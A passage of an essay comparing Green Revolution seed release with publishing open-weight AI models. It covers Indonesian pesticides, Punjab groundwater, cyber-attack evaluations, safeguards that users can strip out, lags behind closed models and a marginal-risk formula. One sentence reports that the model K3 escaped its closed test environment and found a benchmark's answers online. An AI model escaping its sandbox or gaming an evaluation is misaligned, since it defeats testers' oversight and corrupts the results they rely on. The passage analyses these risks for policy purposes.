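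Government policy had a lot to do with this. Indonesia spent about $50 million a year on pesticide subsidies in the 1970s and more than $150 million a year in the mid-1980s. Farmers who bought seed on credit had to take fertiliser and pesticide with it, and were told to spray on a fixed schedule whether or not they had seen pests. In some areas, village officials cut down the crops of farmers who hadn't planted the latest varieties, or soldiers enforced the planting. The rice was vulnerable to pests but didn't need scheduled spraying. Researchers have found that extra fertiliser clearly raises the new rice's yields, but extra insecticide doesn't measurably raise them.

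### Indonesia's reforms and their reversal

Local officials didn't want to embarrass their superiors, so their estimates of crop losses shrank at each level of the bureaucracy. President Suharto learned the true extent of the damage only after farmers from his home village appealed to his brother and an investigation followed. In October 1986, scientists took matchboxes of insects and spiders into the president's office to explain how predators control pests. He banned the use of 57 pesticide products on rice and began phasing out the subsidies.

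The first attempt to retrain farmers failed. The government gave the job to its existing advisers, who spent $4.19 million in seven months and reached less than a tenth of their target of 10,300 farmers. Fewer than a quarter of the trainees entered a rice field during the course.

In 1989, the government tried "farmer field schools", with American money and technical help from FAO. About 25 farmers met every week for a growing season, counted the insects in a sprayed plot and an unsprayed one, and decided for themselves what to do. Before the schools, participants sprayed an average of 2.8 times a season. Afterwards the average was less than once, and most stopped altogether. Their yields were slightly higher than those of other farmers. People who were already open to change may have been more likely to join, so this comparison could overstate the schools' effect.

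By 1999, more than a million farmers had attended the field schools, and planthoppers were no longer a serious problem in Indonesia. The pesticide ban had come about ten years after the first major losses, and the field schools took several more years to reach large numbers of farmers. Donors weren't entirely consistent either, as the World Bank first lent $70 million for the older advisory system that had delivered the packages, and then lent $32 million to expand the field schools.

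The correction didn't last. Suharto resigned in 1998, the programme ended the next year, and the government loosened its controls on pesticide sales. Pesticide imports rose from $50 million in 2000 to almost $300 million in 2012. Dealers attracted farmers with free T-shirts and lotteries for televisions and pilgrimages to Mecca. Severe outbreaks returned in 2009, and Thorburn thinks the losses approached or exceeded those of the 1980s. The field schools had trained only about 2% of Indonesia's rice farmers and farm workers.

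Thorburn knew many of the people who ran the programme, and he warns that Indonesian statistics on pests are poor. But Horgan describes the same pattern across Asia, where outbreaks eased in the 1990s, perhaps because farmers were spraying less, and returned from about 2005. *An update of the Worldwide Integrated Assessment (WIA) on systemic pesticides* links the return to neonicotinoids, a newer class of insecticide.

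### Groundwater in Punjab

The new varieties needed a reliable supply of water, and in the Indian state of Punjab much of it came from wells. In 1989, the water table was more than ten metres down in 14.8% of the state, according to PANJ Foundation's *Groundwater Governance in Punjab* (2024). That share had risen to 44% by 2002 and 68% by 2019. Punjab now averages 36 tube wells per square kilometre of farmland.

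Farmers in Punjab are still pumping groundwater much faster than rain and rivers replace it. In 2025, they and other users took out 26.27 billion cubic metres, which is 156% of the 16.8 billion they could have taken sustainably, according to NDTV's *Punjab's farmers dig deeper as groundwater levels keep falling*. The latest figure, for 2025–26, is slightly better at 152%. Irrigation takes about 95% of the water, according to *Punjab's groundwater crisis* in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth.

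One set of measurements seems to contradict this. The Tribune's *57 per cent wells in Punjab show rise in groundwater levels* reports official data in which water levels rose over ten years in most of the monitored wells, usually by less than two metres, and fell in 43%. If extraction exceeds recharge by half, levels ought to be falling in most wells. Perhaps the official estimate of recharge is too low, or perhaps the worst depletion is concentrated around the wells where levels fell. Either way, a rise of a metre or two would be a small recovery where the water has dropped by much more.

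SANDRP's *Groundwater 2025 depletion and contamination rising* (2026), from a South Asian network that follows rivers and dams, blames water-intensive crops and subsidised electricity. A farmer who pays little or nothing for the power to run a pump has little reason to switch it off. National food policy also encourages pumping, since India relies on Punjab to fill its public grain stocks. According to The Tribune, one member of parliament told his colleagues that the state supplied 47% of the wheat and 21% of the rice in those stocks.

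It is hard to say how much of the groundwater depletion was due to the seed. Early-maturing varieties let farmers grow more than one crop a year, which takes more water, but they wouldn't have depleted the groundwater where canals supplied enough water or pumping was expensive. The subsidies probably matter a great deal, although these figures don't separate their effect from that of the crops.

Correction of groundwater overuse has been slow. Canal water has eased the pressure on groundwater in some districts, and India's Central Ground Water Board describes programmes that encourage farmers to grow less paddy rice. But groundwater was still over-exploited in 111 of Punjab's 153 administrative blocks in 2025, more than half a century after the new wheat arrived.

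### Who gained

Countries that grew a lot of wheat and rice gained earlier than countries that depended on millet, sorghum or cassava. Gollin and colleagues estimated that without the Green Revolution, the third of countries most exposed to it would have been 58% poorer in 2010, and the least exposed third 31% poorer. These figures are uncertain, like the other income estimates, but it is believable that the most exposed countries gained more. The difference in timing helps explain why South-East Asia pulled ahead of Africa. African farmers have since begun to catch up, and scattered evidence suggests that their use of modern varieties grew as much in the 2000s as in the previous four decades.

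Within a country, a new variety could reduce the income of farmers who did not plant it, because larger harvests elsewhere lowered the price of their crop. Suppose two neighbours each harvest two tonnes of rice and sell it for $200 a tonne, so each earns $400. One adopts a new variety, spends an extra $50 on fertiliser and harvests three tonnes. Many other farmers do the same, and the price falls to $160. The adopter now earns $480, or $430 after paying for the extra fertiliser. The neighbour still harvests two tonnes but earns only $320. People who buy their rice, including many of the poor, benefit from the lower price. CGIAR acknowledges in its summary of the *World Development* study that farmers who were unable or unwilling to adopt the new varieties may have lost income.

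The people least able to adopt the new technology were often the poorest. *How to Improve the Social Benefits of Agricultural Research*, one of the sharper critiques, published in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that many smallholders couldn't get credit or afford fertiliser. Research organisations also tried new technology with "successful" farmers first, hoping it would then spread to others. The article concludes that the Green Revolution increased rural inequality and did little to reduce food insecurity.

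The first half of that conclusion is plausible, although the article supports it with more argument than measurement. The second half, that the new seed did little for hungry people, is difficult to accept because infant deaths fell faster where the seed spread, including in poorer households. The seed could have widened the gap between large and small farmers while still reducing deaths among small farmers' children.

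### Changed diets

According to the same article, the new wheat displaced more nutritious legumes in India. Consistent with this, Gollin and colleagues found that farmers across the developing world gave more of their land to crops with high-yielding varieties and less to crops without them. Lentils and chickpeas didn't get such varieties until the 1980s, and their yields have improved less than those of cereals. The main cause in this case was the order in which the centres improved the crops, and a centre that had started with lentils might have shifted diets toward legumes.

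Von der Goltz and colleagues also cite some evidence that extra calories and fat from the Green Revolution worsened the health of adults in India. This harm takes decades to appear, so it is easy to miss in a study of infants.

CIMMYT's largest attempt to improve nutrition through seed went badly. In the 1960s, experts thought a lack of protein was the main nutritional problem in poor countries, and the centre set out to breed maize with better protein. The UN Development Programme spent $64 million (in 2020 dollars) on the work between 1971 and 1984. By 1975, most nutritionists had decided that a lack of calories was the bigger problem, but the programme carried on. The new maize yielded less than ordinary maize and attracted more insects. CIMMYT's breeders also worked hard to make it look exactly like ordinary maize, so buyers could not recognise it and had no reason to pay more. The centre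 closed the programme in the 1990s, and donors later revived it for Africa with little more success.

### Land spared or land cleared

Norman Borlaug, the leading wheat breeder of the Green Revolution, argued that higher yields would protect forests. If a village needs 100 tonnes of grain and its yield rises from one tonne per hectare to two, it can feed itself from 50 hectares instead of 100. But if the village can sell grain elsewhere, the higher yield makes each hectare worth more, which gives farmers a reason to clear more land.

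Gollin and colleagues found that Borlaug was right on balance. Higher yields reduced the amount of land under food crops, or at least slowed its growth. The effect on total cropland was smaller because that total includes crops like cotton and tobacco, which the new food varieties didn't directly affect. Slower population growth may have helped too. The harm that many people feared most from higher yields doesn't seem to have happened overall, but these are national figures, so particular forests may still have disappeared because farming had become more profitable.

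### How much credit the seed deserves

Critics also dispute the claim that the Green Revolution saved the world from famine. *How to Improve the Social Benefits of Agricultural Research* notes that India's food production had been rising steadily for more than 15 years before farmers there began planting the new wheat in 1967. That earlier growth is a good reason not to credit the seed with the whole increase since then. It does little to weaken the findings of Gollin and colleagues, though, because they measured how far improved crops moved ahead of other crops in the same country, and a general improvement in Indian farming would have raised both.

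Critics also question how CGIAR counts its successes. Adoption studies may include farmers who planted only a ten-metre square under a researcher's supervision, and may still include farmers who gave up the next season. The centres also depend on donors, who like to see adoption figures rise. These are reasons to treat the figure of 221 million hectares with some caution. The yield estimates are more reliable because they come mostly from national harvest statistics.

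The defenders have interests too. Gollin and his co-authors disclosed that he sat on the CGIAR panel that assesses the network's impact while he was working on early drafts of the study. They also say that they left out environmental damage, so their estimate that the developing world would have lost $83 trillion of output by 2010 through a ten-year delay doesn't subtract the damage to Punjab's water or Indonesia's rice. The infant mortality estimates do include some of the damage, because any babies who died from exposure to farm chemicals would count against the new varieties, and these estimates still show a large net benefit.

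### Why people could correct many of the harms

Nobody intended these harms. Pesticide dealers wanted to sell their products, and officials wanted to meet their production targets. Once farmers had seen for themselves that spiders were eating the planthoppers, most stopped spraying, because stopping saved them money. Teaching works much less well on people who want to do damage, and such people are a bigger concern with AI than with rice.

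The harms also developed slowly enough for people to respond. IRRI saw small patches of hopperburn on its experimental farm in 1964, two years before it released its first famous rice variety and about a decade before the heavy losses. Punjab's water table took 30 years to reach its 2019 state. But a government can put off dealing with a problem that gets only slightly worse each year, and Punjab's subsidies are a fair example.

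Most of the damage, such as dead rice fields and dry wells, was easy to see without laboratory tests. But visible damage leads to a correction only if the news reaches someone with the power to act, and in Indonesia the farmers knew about the outbreak long before the president did.

Above all, farmers could replace the seed. They plant rice every season and have little reason to keep growing a variety that planthoppers destroy, so a better one can take over within a few years. CGIAR's centres could breed replacements from the traditional varieties in their genebanks.

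That supply of replacements is limited. Fewer than 10% of the cultivated rice varieties screened show even moderate resistance to the brown planthopper. Scientists have identified more than 80 places in the rice genome linked to resistance against planthoppers and leafhoppers, but Horgan thinks only about 10 to 15 genes are still useful for breeding against the brown planthopper. Planthoppers that had adapted to resistant rice could still feed on it after several generations on ordinary rice. A resistance gene that has failed is therefore probably lost to breeders for good. The free exchange of seed has helped use up such genes across a whole continent at once.

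## How releasing a capable model differs from releasing seed

Farmers gave up rice varieties that planthoppers destroyed, because better varieties earned them more. Someone who uses an AI model to break into computers has no such reason to give it up, because the ability that makes it dangerous is the one they want. Anyone who has seed or model weights can multiply and change them without asking the centre that made them, but the two differ a lot in how fast this happens and in what a hostile person can do with the result.

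### Copying and adapting

Suppose a breeder receives five grams of wheat seed, and every gram she sows yields 40. She has 200 grams after one season, 8 kilograms after two and 320 kilograms after three. At 100 kilograms per hectare, that is enough to sow about three hectares. Each round takes land, labour and several months.

Copying weights takes hours. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). If each takes up one byte, a connection that carries a billion bits per second could download the model in a little over six hours:

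2.8 trillion bytes × 8 bits ÷ 1 billion bits per second = 22,400 seconds

Running a model of this size takes many expensive chips, so most people couldn't do it at home. They can rent the chips, though, and the hardware needed for a given level of performance shrinks quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year or less (*Open-weight models*).

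Seed also has to suit the soil, climate and pests of the place where it grows, whereas a model works the same way wherever it runs. A model may need further training, known as fine-tuning, to handle a neglected language or local farming knowledge, but this is much faster than breeding a new plant variety, which takes years. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that people can also use fine-tuning to add or strengthen dangerous abilities.

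The slow work of adapting seed delayed the Green Revolution in Africa, and the delay badly hurt African farmers. With a dangerous product, such a delay would give people time to prepare, but model weights can be used with very little delay after release.

### Recall and tracing

Neither a seed centre nor a model developer can recall what it has released, but farmers soon replace a bad variety. Seger and colleagues observed that a developer can't make anyone install a fix for a flaw in a published model, and that malicious users have good reason not to install it. An old copy of a model also works as well as it did when it was released, and becomes less useful to an attacker only as defenders fix the weaknesses it can exploit.

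Crop material is easier to trace than a copied model. Even if someone hides a transfer that the SMTA requires them to report, the plants grow in open fields, and a laboratory can compare their DNA with the genebank's sample. A copied model can run on a private computer where outsiders can't observe it. Developers can attach a licence to the weights, which most companies will probably respect but criminals won't.

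In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes what a developer gives up by publishing a model's weights. A company that keeps the weights private can monitor its users, improve its safeguards when somebody finds a flaw in them, and withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it permanently loses these options.

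### What a hostile user gets

AISI's tests suggest that the best open-weight models are much more useful to an attacker than wheat seed is. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the institute compared an upgraded version of Moonshot's model, whose weights came out in November, with a closed model that the American company Anthropic released in June. The two were about equally good at attacking three simulated computer networks.

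*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes a simulated company network with up-to-date antivirus software on every machine, where a successful attack took 23 steps. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed it in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. In a harder version, the models started outside the network without a password. Kimi succeeded once in ten attempts, at a cost of about $42, and Mythos 5 never quite finished. With so few attempts, these small differences are weak evidence that Kimi is more capable.

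The testers had switched off Mythos 5's safeguards but ran Kimi as Moonshot had released it, and Kimi refused nothing. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that in an earlier test by the non-profit SaferAI, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the biology questions whose answers could serve both medicine and weapons.

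The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones because nobody was defending them and setting off alarms didn't count against the models. Neither model could break into the hardest network, which had no known weaknesses. But OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra models broke into it in every run they completed, so open models may soon be able to as well.

### Testing before release

A breeder may test a new wheat line for several seasons, but AI developers have given outside testers much less time. Moonshot announced that it would publish Kimi K3's weights at the end of July 2026. On 23 July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It included a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack.

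K3's overall score was reassuringly low at 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to Shen (2026) in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. But Moonshot then trained K3 further and launched it in October as Kimi K3.1 Pro. The new model solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, up from 33.3% for K3, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

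Anyone with K3's weights could in principle have done the same. Moonshot used a lot of computing power for the extra training, so a lone criminal probably couldn't have matched it, but a government or a rival company might have. Testing the unmodified weights therefore doesn't show the limit of what people can make of them. K3 illustrates why Seger and colleagues recommended in 2023 that developers, before publishing a model, assess how others might modify it.

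Unlike a wheat line in a field trial, an AI model can also take actions that spoil its own test. In August, K3 got out of the closed environment where testers were running it and found a benchmark's answers online.

Some tests come too late to affect the release. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI (2026) completed its assessment on 8 July, when anyone could already have downloaded the weights. The Chinese company DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to evaluate one of its models, which resulted in the *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, DeepSeek could not change or veto the findings, and the two agreed on the fee in advance. This is a good arrangement, but the assessment appeared on 26 November. If "0813" means 13 August, that was more than three months after that version of the model came out.

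Who picks the tests also matters. DeepSeek V4 Pro looked roughly level with the leading American models on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, but it was behind them on a set that CAISI had committed to in advance. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI put the overall lag at about eight months. A public centre doesn't need to impress customers, so it could more easily let outsiders choose the tests and wait for the results.

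### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare. Researchers usually measure it by taking an open model's score and finding out when a closed model first reached it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with a general index of AI capability. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity skills. The main estimates from 2025 and 2026 are:

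| Source | Open models | Skill | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Leading models | General | About 3 months |
| AISI, 2025 | Models released January to September | Cybersecurity | 6 to 10 months |
| Digital Watch, on CAISI's evaluation | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Leading models since January | General | 4 months on average |
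| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |
| Faisal, on AISI's tests, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Attacks on simulated networks | About 4.5 months |

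Part of the variation comes from how people count the lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December, the lag had grown to 93 days because 29 days had passed and nobody had released a better open model. Among older models, the lag at release was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, by Raschka's count.

How far a model lags also depends on the skill. The same Kimi model was about two months behind overall at release, but more than four months behind at attacking networks. Moonshot's attempt to limit the model's hacking skills might explain some of this difference.

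Together, the estimates suggest that open models reach a given level of hacking ability roughly half a year after closed ones. AISI saw the cybersecurity lag shrink between 2025 and July 2026, while Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose slightly, so there is no steady trend. All these estimates measure the lag from the day a closed model became available, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

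Even if the lag between closed and open models stays constant, the danger can grow, because open models keep gaining abilities. Some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has measured came in the spring of 2026, and openly available models had caught up with much of that progress by the end of the year. According to Faisal, the institute expects that during 2027 open-weight models will match the best closed models of December 2026.

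### Safeguards that last

Developers train models to decline harmful requests, but AISI notes that people who have the weights can often reverse this training. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 might resist manipulation through cleverly written requests better than other Chinese open-weight models, but still concluded that people who run such a model on their own computers can get around its safeguards.

In 2023, Seger and colleagues wrote that no method could reliably prevent this. In 2026, AISI held that no current approach guarantees safety, but that combining several could reduce the risk.

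Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may still contain the knowledge, and someone can get it out by removing the refusal. If the model never learned the material, an attacker has to teach it, which takes data, skill and computing power.

Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and also trained a version without these cuts for comparison. The uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting software flaws, against 81% for the version it released. The earlier K3 had solved 33.3%, so the cuts reduced the gain from 57.2 percentage points to 47.7, or by about a sixth.

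This small effect probably has two causes. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with further training, so the cuts presumably didn't remove what K3 had already learned. Hacking is also hard to separate from ordinary programming, because someone who can find and repair a software fault already knows much of how to exploit it. Moonshot wanted an excellent programming model, and K3.1 Pro came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents. Filtering might work better against biological weapons, since some of the knowledge involved is specialised and programmers and farm advisers don't need it.

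Even a small effect can determine whether a released model is more capable than those already open. According to Moonshot, DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. The version of K3.1 Pro that Moonshot released was slightly worse than V4.1-Flash at exploiting flaws, whereas the uncut version would have been better. A public centre could likewise train two versions, publish the weaker one and let vetted security teams use the stronger one under supervision.

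### The case for open release

Many of the arguments for publishing weights also support CGIAR's free seed. They are strongest where companies have little reason to serve the users. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The licence keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. In East Africa, farmers can photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone. Where there is no signal, they could not use a model on a company's server.

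Open weights also make users independent of suppliers. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines, so patients' records stay on site. The developer can't change the model without warning or retire it after the hospital has built a service around it. CGIAR's seed gave national breeding programmes much the same independence.

Price is another attraction. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, says in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that cheaper models can do many routine tasks for as little as a fiftieth of the cost. But CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than a small OpenAI model, depending on the task. Attackers benefit from low prices too. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated a cost of $0.28 for DeepSeek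 V4 Pro.

Publishing weights lets outsiders check a developer's work, and AISI relies on open weights for part of its own safety research. A public consortium in Switzerland has trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the data and training code as well as the weights. This is probably the closest AI has come to how CGIAR works, although the consortium belongs to one country.

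A breeder can usually look up the parents of a CGIAR wheat line, but the user of an open-weight model often can't find out what data it was trained on. Mozilla looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

Some people who want AI to be a public good are wary of complete openness. In their foreword to the study by Stinckwich and colleagues, Stephanie Hung and Antonio Zaballos of the Asian Development Bank warn that requiring developers to open every component could lead to misuse. In another foreword, Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, writes that no AI system has yet been formally recognised under the international standard for digital public goods.

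Defenders of open release also argue that it can improve safety. The lag gives extra time only to people who can use the best closed models. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program may not have that access, and an open model could help her find the program's flaws before an attacker does. Seger and colleagues accepted that openness had helped defenders more than attackers in ordinary software. They expected the balance to shift towards attackers with highly capable AI, because flaws in a model are hard to understand and repair, and the repairs may never reach everyone who uses it.

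Nathan Lambert, who defends open models, argued in the autumn of 2026 that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had released Claude Mythos with open weights in April. Anthropic had restricted the model because of its hacking ability. Lambert's evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and had been available for over a month without much visible harm.

A wave of disclosures of serious software flaws followed, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous. He thought "fine" might be the wrong word for the expensive repairs that software companies now faced. He also pointed out that finding a flaw is often only one of several stages in an attack.

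The wave of disclosures is inconclusive, because defenders find and report flaws too. A month without a disaster is also a short trial for a model that people can keep indefinitely. But Lambert is right that some warnings about Mythos were very strong. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got hold of the model, and nothing on that scale had happened by the time Lambert wrote.

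In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) wrote in June that freely available models had made it impossible to restrict powerful hacking tools to people with good intentions. If so, it is sensible for organisations to concentrate on their defences, but a public centre still has to decide whether releasing its own model would make defence harder.

Finally, open release can keep a few companies from controlling AI. Seger and colleagues took this benefit seriously, along with those for research and scrutiny. In 2023, they thought that existing models were arguably not yet capable of causing the most extreme harm. But they expected some later models to be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, and suggested gradual release or controlled access for researchers instead. Controlled access can allow a good deal of outside scrutiny, but it is a poor substitute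 for independence because whoever grants access can withdraw it.

### Measuring marginal risk

The marginal risk of a centre's release depends on what other developers are going to publish anyway. A simple formula makes this clearer. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a restricted model at month 0, and defenders need D months to prepare for it. Open models from other developers match it at month Lo, and the centre releases a model with the same capability at month Lc. The centre's release then adds this many months of exposure:

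max(0, D − min(Lo, Lc)) − max(0, D − Lo)

The expression before the central minus sign is the number of months in which attackers have an open model but defenders aren't ready. The expression after it is the number of months of exposure there would have been without the centre.

Suppose defenders need nine months, and other open models arrive after six, which is close to the lag that Epoch AI found in cybersecurity. If the centre releases its model after four months, it adds two months of exposure:

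max(0, 9 − 4) − max(0, 9 − 6) = 5 − 3 = 2

If it waits until month 12, it adds none:

max(0, 9 − 6) − max(0, 9 − 6) = 3 − 3 = 0

When defenders need longer than Lo, the extra exposure equals the centre's lead over other open developers. If defenders needed three years in this example, a release at month 4 would still add only two months, because the formula counts only the exposure before the centre's rivals catch up.

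The estimate of D will usually be rough. A large software company might repair a flaw in days, while a water utility with old equipment might take years, and a single number can't reflect both. The formula also gives every month of exposure the same weight, whether the capability helps people write convincing scam emails or build a biological weapon.

The formula also omits the effect of published methods. Suppose the centre holds back its model until month 12 but publishes a cheaper training method early on. Other developers use the method and release their own open models at month 4 instead of month 6. Exposure rises from three months to five, even though the centre released its own model last. With the new Lo of 4, the formula gives an extra exposure of zero and leaves out the two months the centre added. Former staff can have the same effect if they take what they learned to another developer.

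The formula can also make a release look worse than it is, because it leaves out defensive uses. If the centre publishes its model at month 4, and small software projects use it to fix their flaws sooner, D might fall from nine months to seven. Exposure would then be 7 − 4 = 3 months, the same as without the centre. In this example, the release would reduce exposure overall only if it sped up the defenders by more than two months.

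### Would a lagging centre be harmless?

Under the formula, a centre could safely publish everything only if it trailed other open developers. Models from EFAI and most of the other proposed centres would probably trail the frontier, but trailing closed developers isn't enough. In the example with the two extra months, the centre is four months behind the closed frontier but two months ahead of every open rival.

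The effect of a centre's release could also change without any change in its own models. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Chinese and about three months behind the closed frontier, while the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Suppose defenders need nine months to prepare and a centre is four months behind the frontier. Its release would add nothing to the time defenders are exposed, because Chinese open models are already ahead of it. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights, leaving American open models as the best available, the same release would add two months. A centre would therefore need a recent estimate of how far open models lag the frontier each time it published something.

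The lag also differs between skills. Epoch AI found that open models were about seven months behind at following furniture assembly instructions, compared with four months in general. A centre that specialised in biology or AI agents could be mediocre overall and still publish the most capable open model for one dangerous task.

Even a model well behind the most capable ones can be dangerous. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Firefox's developers had published in the browser's code but hadn't yet delivered to users. GLM-5.3 turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

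Epoch AI's own measure put this model six or seven months behind the closed frontier on cybersecurity. That lag didn't matter much, because the flaws were new. Defenders never finish preparing for this kind of attack, since every published fix gives attackers another chance until users receive it. A second model like GLM-5.3 would still add little risk. But the first open model with a new ability of this kind could do a lot of damage, even if closed models had had it for half a year.

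A trailing model might also cause harm if it became popular. Governments might trust a publicly funded model more than a company's and build many services on it. Seger and colleagues warned that flaws in a general-purpose model can spread to the products developers build on it. A single weakness could then affect tax offices, schools and clinics in many countries at once, much as one insect could feed on closely related rice across much of Asia. The marginal-risk formula doesn't account for this because it compares models only by capability and doesn't include how many people depend on them.

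The formula also causes a problem when each developer applies it separately. Suppose a public centre and a company both have a dangerous model ready to publish in month 6, nobody else has one, and defenders need until month 9 to prepare. Each developer calculates that its own release adds nothing, because the other is about to publish anyway. Both publish, and defenders face three months of exposure, for which neither developer is responsible under the formula. The two could avoid this exposure by agreeing to wait until month 9, but a European centre would have to reach that agreement with companies such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, over which its member governments have little influence.

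## Whether pooling would produce more safety research

A public centre could give everyone better ways to test and control a dangerous model, though it can't make other developers hold one back. If its researchers learn how to tell when a model is deceiving its testers, every country benefits, including those that paid nothing. Each government and company will therefore tend to spend less on such research than it is worth to the world. Supporters conclude that pooling would correct this underspending and make AI safer.

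Suppose a research project costs 100 and is worth 30 to each of ten countries. No country would pay for it alone, because it would lose 70, even though the project is worth 300 to the ten together. If they split the cost equally, each pays 10 for a net gain of 20.

A country that refuses to pay still gets the full 30, so all ten are tempted not to pay. But a small group of willing governments can be enough to fund the project. Four countries could pay 25 each and still gain 5 each, whereas three would have to pay 33 each and would lose money.

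One payer could also solve the problem alone if it valued the result at more than 100. A large country might value it that much, and so might a rich philanthropist who cares about people everywhere. Philanthropists like this already fund AI safety research.

### What funders already spend

The figures below come from three sources. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) is Coefficient Giving's account of its own spending; it is the largest philanthropic funder in the field and was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) is a digest from Manifund, an online donation platform. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026) presents a data set on the field's history up to June 2026.

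| Funder | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 2024 | $168 million |
| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | $351 million |
| Coefficient Giving | 2026, expected | More than $1 billion |
| All 13 philanthropic funders in Manifund's table | 2026, expected | About $1.85 billion |
| Five public funders in Britain, Canada, the United States and Australia, from *A genealogy of AI safety* | All years to June 2026 | About $309 million |

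The $1.85 billion is the sum of Manifund's estimates for each funder. It overstates spending on research, because some of the money is counted twice as it passes through two funders on the list, and some pays for policy work, training and other causes. Even so, philanthropic spending has grown severalfold in two years. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, but philanthropy has probably regained the lead. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, more than the data set records for the five public funders over all years.

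Governments are still adding money. In October 2026, Britain assigned £415 million to four AI security programmes, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). At least some of the money will pay for cyber defences, which protect the public without making AI models safer.

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend and stay under human control, receives much less funding than the totals suggest. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in 2024. That is about 7% of the $168 million in the table, which also covers other technical work, security and efforts to build up the field.

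Company spending is harder to find. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) suggests that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* counts publications instead, but warns that the count may not reflect what it is meant to measure. Investors have also put about $268 million into safety start-ups, so they evidently expect some of this work to make a profit. A company can charge for a monitoring tool more easily than for a general discovery about how models learn.

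These sums can't settle whether safety research is underfunded, because that depends on what more research would achieve. If another $1 billion cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point, it would be worth ten times its cost:

0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion

These numbers are invented, but the possible losses are so large that the field could be underfunded even at several times its present budget.

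Relying on one rich donor is also risky. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the $1.85 billion. In 2022, the FTX Future Fund gave at least $18.7 million to AI safety in half a year. Then the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed, and some recipients had to return their grants. Ten governments are less likely to all stop funding at the same time, although several can cut their contributions in the same few years, as happened at CGIAR.

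### Where the researchers would come from

More money helps only if there are people to hire, and Coefficient Giving reports having more promising projects than people to work on them. If a new centre hires 60 researchers and 45 of them leave other safety jobs, the field grows by 15. If those 45 also get a fifth more done in their new jobs, that adds the work of another nine, so the centre would be paying for 60 researchers and adding the work of 24.

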